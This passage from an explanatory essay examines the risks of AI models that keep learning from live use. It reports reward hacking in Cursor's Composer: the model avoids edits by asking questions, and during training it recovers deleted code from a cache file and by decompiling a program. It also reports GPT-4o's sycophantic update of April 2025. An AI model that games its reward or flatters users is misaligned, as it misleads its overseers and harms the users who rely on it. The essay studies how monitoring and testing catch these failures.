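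The model also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They say the number of edits would otherwise have fallen steeply. The share of edits that stay in the code might not have revealed the problem, because it can rise when a model avoids difficult edits.

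A KL limit could have slowed both changes but would not have ruled them out. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use because real users notice when a model isn't helping, so each attempt exposes a fault that engineers can fix. This is reasonable when users can see the problem and the company can correct it quickly. But the fault affects users before engineers can fix it, and in a hospital it would affect patients.

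Frequent releases also create more chances for tests to miss a bad version. With a new version every five hours, Cursor could make almost five releases a day. If each had a 1% chance of being worse in a way the tests missed, there would be a bad release about every three weeks. Small losses could also accumulate if engineers compare each version only with the previous one. A test might ignore a fall of 0.1%, but 100 such falls would add up to nearly 10%. Engineers can detect this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

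### What changed in later Composer models

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in simulated coding sessions. Training software usually estimates KL from samples, and Cursor found that the choice of estimator matters. Many programs average (r − 1) − ln r, where r is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a sampled output. This works well when the policies are similar but becomes extremely noisy when they are far apart, so Cursor averages −ln r instead. The same choice matters for a live controller, because an engineer who uses KL as an alarm needs a reliable estimate when the policy has moved a long way.

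During training, Cursor also tests versions of the model on a fixed copy of its production software, so that changes in the surrounding tools don't affect the results. It draws its main test set, CursorBench, from its own engineers' coding sessions because it found that public tests predicted usefulness poorly. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5.

Cursor's Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, found new ways to exploit its training tasks. In some of these tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a program and asked the model to reimplement it. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled a program to reconstruct the code it needed. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring tools. The exploits happened in simulated tasks, so they didn't reach users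 through a live update.

In training Composer 2.5, Cursor used a KL term to correct the model's mistakes rather than to impose a trust region. When the model made a mistake, Cursor added a hint to its instructions and recorded how the hint changed its output. Cursor then used the KL term to train the model to respond the same way without the hint. In its accounts of these two later models, Cursor doesn't say whether the five-hour cycle of learning from users continued.

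### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI released a new version of GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's checks.

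OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

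A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version, and the problem was partly that they liked it for the wrong reasons. This also weakens the argument that live users expose reward hacking, since they may complain about broken code but are less likely to object to flattery.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the effect, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The problem may have affected many people, since 500 million used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

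OpenAI trained this update as a batch before release, partly on ratings that users had already given, and the released version did not keep learning from new conversations. That made it easier to identify the bad version and restore the old one. In a system like Composer's, approval from users who enjoyed the flattery could have shaped another update within hours. The same gap in the tests would then have let the behaviour grow from one release to the next.

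OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behavioural concerns even when the A/B results are good. A hospital needs a similar rule. If nurses report that a ward feels wrong while the measured reward is rising, staff should stop the trial and find out why.

### Robots and buildings that learned in use

Robots have learned on real hardware, but mostly in short, supervised experiments. For example, Haarnoja and colleagues' experiment with a walking robot took two hours, and Zhou and colleagues' experiment with a robot arm took 18 minutes. These results show that live learning can improve a physical system quickly, but they don't show that it stays safe over months of unsupervised use.

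Luo and colleagues' cooling controller provides more relevant evidence because it kept learning while it ran two commercial facilities, and the old controls regularly took over. It used about 9% and 13% less energy at the two sites than those controls did under similar conditions. But the daily updates were only one part of the system, so the savings don't show how much live learning contributed.

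A controller that engineers train in advance and then freeze can't provide evidence about live updates, however long it runs, because it never makes any. A controller that runs only in shadow mode can't either, although shadow mode is a useful release test. Ali and colleagues, for example, found their early learner's drift by replaying recorded data, before the learner had moved any valves.

Field trials in buildings also collect less data than a reliable test needs. Mulayim and colleagues' trial in an occupied house lasted a month. If each day counted as one episode with a return between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of 0.22 after 30 days. A problem that occurs on one day in 100 would have a 74% chance of not appearing in that time, and staff would need about 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

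A hospital can't wait that long before every update, so it would have to make fewer updates and test each one on stored data from heatwaves and equipment failures as well as in a live trial. During the trial, it would also need to monitor temperatures at the beds and keep the old policy ready to take over. Restoring the old policy would take seconds, but an overheated ward could take hours to cool, so staff should switch back well before the temperature reaches its safety limit.
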